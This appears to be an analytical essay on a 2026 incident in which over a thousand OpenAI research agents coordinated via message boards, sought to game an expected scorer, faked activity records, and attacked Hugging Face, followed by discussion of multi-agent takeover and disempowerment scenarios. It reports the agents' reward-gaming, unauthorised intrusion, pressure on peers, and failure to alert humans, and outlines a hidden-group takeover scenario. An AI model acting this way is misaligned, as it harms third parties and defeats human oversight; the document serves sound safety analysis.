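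OpenAI later let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the trouble to impossible tasks included by accident. Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. One posted a request for help on 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had written almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

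Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to obtain the answer to any of their tasks. They did not submit these answers because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automatic scorer would check how they got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. On 11 July, agents began breaking into Hugging Face, mainly to find information about the scorer. About 700 took part in the attack.

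OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that they were its own until a week later.

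The group could do some things that a lone agent couldn't. In several experiments, an agent risked wrecking its own run so that the others could learn from the result. Agents whose budgets were running out passed their notes to successors. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's results alone. But the group never found the general cheat it was looking for, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and one accidentally impersonated another.

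So working together probably didn't help the agents pass their test, but it made them far more dangerous to a company that wasn't involved in the test.

### Recruitment, a shared model or shared tasks

So many agents may have joined because other agents recruited them, because copies of one model separately produced the same idea, or because similar tasks led them all to act the same way.

The timing is good evidence that messages from other agents mattered. On the morning of 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack jumped from about 20% after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. It eventually passed 90%, even among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. The information on the board changed during those hours, while the agents' model and tasks stayed the same.

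Few of them were following orders, though. Most already had a motive, and the board gave them the means to act on it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, while 25 had received an assignment from another agent or were dividing up work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, produced these counts, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them closely.

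Agents kept inventing the same things, which is evidence for a shared model. A different message board appeared five hours before the one that caught on. Two agents separately thought of setting up personal mailboxes before there was any clear case of copying. At least three seem to have found ways to fake entries in their own activity records before another agent's version spread. That version probably spread because it came with ready-made code and instructions. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model, but that figure means little unless we know what share of all launched agents did.

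OpenAI attributes part of the behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Since May, agents had also been using improvised message boards during training, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The copies were therefore already disposed to look for one another when the test began.

The tasks mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had, partly because an agent that solves its task has no reason to look for help. The paper about ExploitGym was another shared input, and it gave agents the same false belief about the scorer.

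One agent combined two of these explanations in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

As Wu and colleagues also point out, we can't tell the explanations apart just by observing that agents gathered in one place. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to repeat the test in a properly sealed environment and change one condition at a time.

| Change to the test | What a large fall in attacks would suggest |
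| --- | --- |
| Agents can't detect one another | Interaction was necessary |
| Agents run on models without this training | The shared model was necessary |
| Every task is solvable | The impossible tasks were necessary |

Each of the three changes might stop the attacks on its own. In that case, nobody could attribute a third of the damage to interaction, just as nobody could say what share of a fire was caused by oxygen. The first row would still show how much damage the agents would have done without interacting.

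Outsiders can't currently run these tests because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues could never query it. METR also wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Arguments that interaction adds a lot

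The attack involved agents that knowingly broke rules, but some researchers argue that a population of agents could cause a catastrophe even if none of them knowingly broke a rule. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies automating their management one after another because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and keep increasing production. By the time people realise that this production is using up things they need to live, such as clean water, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

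Critch calls the competition in this story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning it continues even if somebody replaces the agents in it. Making one company's AI more considerate wouldn't help much, because a less considerate competitor would take the company's customers.

The Hugging Face incident gives this idea mixed support. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped at once, including those of all 11 agents that an AI classifier had picked as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, so removing enough agents did weaken the attack. But other agents can continue a project at least a week later if its files survive. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

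*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, people lose much of their leverage. Changes in one area also speed up changes in another, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence laws. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and the loss could become permanent because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

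Nobody has observed this process, so the evidence has to come from analogies. Governments that live on oil revenue also need their citizens' work less, and many are undemocratic. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' work. It's also unclear how much of the danger comes from interaction between agents, since companies would compete to replace workers even if their AI systems never communicated.

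The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative ones in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. Suppose a society has 100 units of reserves, each crisis destroys 10, and people rebuild 6 before the next one. The society survives 23 crises and fails in the 24th, although that crisis is no worse than the others.

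A record of successful recoveries can mislead for this reason, but the argument holds only if people rebuild less than they lose. Sometimes they rebuild more, as American exchanges did when they adopted trading limits on individual shares after the 2010 Flash Crash. To test the argument, researchers would need to measure whether recovery from similar shocks is getting slower.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI with general, human-level ability might first appear as a network of limited agents, each good at different things. Developers who tested each agent separately would miss it. The results that agents reached together in July offer some support, but those agents were mostly copies of one very capable model, not narrow specialists. The finding that ten copies of a model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters doesn't count against the idea,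 because it concerns agents that all answer the same question. When agents divide up a job, adding more of them can help even if they share every blind spot.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the METR and Redwood investigation, describes a more sudden danger in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Cotra suggests that a group of agents could hide inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and recruit newer models. If the company handed more and more of its work to those models, the group could come to control the development of AI, and governments might by then depend on it.

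She thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months. Her claim is about ability, and she acknowledges that the agents in July weren't trying hard to be sneaky. They were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, and investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by humans. However, the agents that picked up their predecessors' material on 19 July ran on a model that had not been involved before, which is a small step of the kind her scenario requires.

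### Have the failures so far been reversible?

Sudden failures aren't necessarily permanent, and slow ones aren't necessarily easy to undo.

| | People recovered | People couldn't recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | The 2010 Flash Crash, the Hugging Face attack | A hidden group of agents takes over an AI company (hypothetical) |
| Slow | The booksellers' prices that rose day after day | People gradually lose their economic and political power (hypothetical) |

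Only hypothetical cases appear on the right. Automated systems have been failing together for decades, so this is a reason to doubt that interaction adds much catastrophic risk. But the record is small, and future agents will differ from the trading programs that produced most of it.

In each of these recoveries, someone outside the loop was also unharmed and able to break it. An exchange paused trading, a bookseller noticed an absurd price, and Hugging Face revoked the agents' access. The scenarios of Kulveit and Cotra are frightening because in them, this outsider is gone. We may therefore learn more about the risk by asking how many vital systems still have someone who can switch the agents off and manage without them than by asking how often past failures reversed themselves.

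### Do operators adapt fast enough?

Operators usually learn from failures, as the exchanges did. OpenAI's record before the attack is less reassuring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's own account gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board. |
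| 27 June | An alert leads staff to similar activity, and they advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the shared service unavailable. OpenAI takes it offline and fixes weaknesses. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board by a different method. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the test. |

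OpenAI responded in early July, but it treated the problem as a software fault. The managers in charge of incident response hadn't understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The repairs therefore didn't change the agents' reasons for seeking each other out, and the agents had a new meeting place within about a day of the tests resuming.

After the attack, OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment and shut down the research model. It has since found in tests that the instructions and software used with its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems in ExploitGym. But if the population of agents grew by the same factor, the expected number of first offenders would be the same as before.

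### One agent or many?

If copies of a model share their goals and habits, it may be simpler to treat them as one agent that can be in many places. The attack would then be an ordinary case of one misaligned system, and interaction would have added only scale. Much of the agents' behaviour fits this description. They understood each other's cryptic messages at once, rarely tried to free-ride on others' work, and sometimes gave up their own chances to help the group.

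But a single agent wouldn't need to persuade others, as some of these agents did. Some hesitated before sacrificing their runs, and others pressured them. Agents invented a digital signature system because they couldn't be sure who had written a message. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed it complied. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, although they were a different model.

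Even if copies count as one agent, testing one isolated copy would have given OpenAI little information about what 1,200 connected copies would do.

### Would well-behaved agents stop a collective failure?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Critch that stories like his depend heavily on individual AI systems failing their owners. If each company's AI were trustworthy and capable, he argued, it would warn people where competition was leading and help them agree to stop.

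A larger population makes such warnings more likely if agents act independently, but copies of a model can all stay silent, just as they can all make the same mistake. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a person, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one did. In about 1,300 transcripts, however, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of agents considering alerting a person, and none followed through.

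This shows that many witnesses aren't much protection if they all share the same disposition. It doesn't refute Christiano, because these agents weren't well behaved to begin with. Some agents also saw no way to reach a person, and others reported problems to the message board instead. Giving agents a working channel to a human would be an easy precaution, and it would help distinguish unwillingness to report from lack of opportunity.

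Other experiments provide better evidence that some agents can stop a failure. Agents that had been warned about mind viruses often persuaded infected ones to clean their files. This worked because one agent's refusal broke a link in the chain of infection. In a bank run, by contrast, a depositor who correctly foresees the collapse has a reason to withdraw and make it worse. Well-behaved agents therefore need to be able to commit to a joint solution as well as see the problem. The agents in the simulated fishery foresaw their collapse but failed to agree on a solution.

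### Estimates of the size

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was published five months before the attack. It describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely people are to lose control of AI. It gives no estimate of its own for that probability, or for how much interaction between agents would contribute to it.

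Surveys do provide estimates of the risk from AI as a whole. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. These questions didn't separate harm by single systems from harm by populations of agents, and all the answers predate the attack by years.

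Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. This is one investigator's informal sense of how far AI behaviour has moved towards takeover, not the probability of one, and the remaining steps could be much harder.

None of these figures shows how much of the risk comes from interaction between AI systems. To estimate that, a forecaster would have to give two probabilities of catastrophe, one for the AI systems people build and one for the same systems if they could not interact. The second case is hard to imagine for anything like Critch's automated economy, in which the companies exist to trade with each other.

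A forecaster could estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that a harmful loop starts in something people can't live without, that nobody outside can stop it in time, and that the damage is permanent. Illustrative values of 20%, 10% and 10% would give 0.2%. Past failures give some guidance on the first two probabilities, but there are no cases from which to estimate the third, and raising it from 10% to 50% would multiply the result by five.
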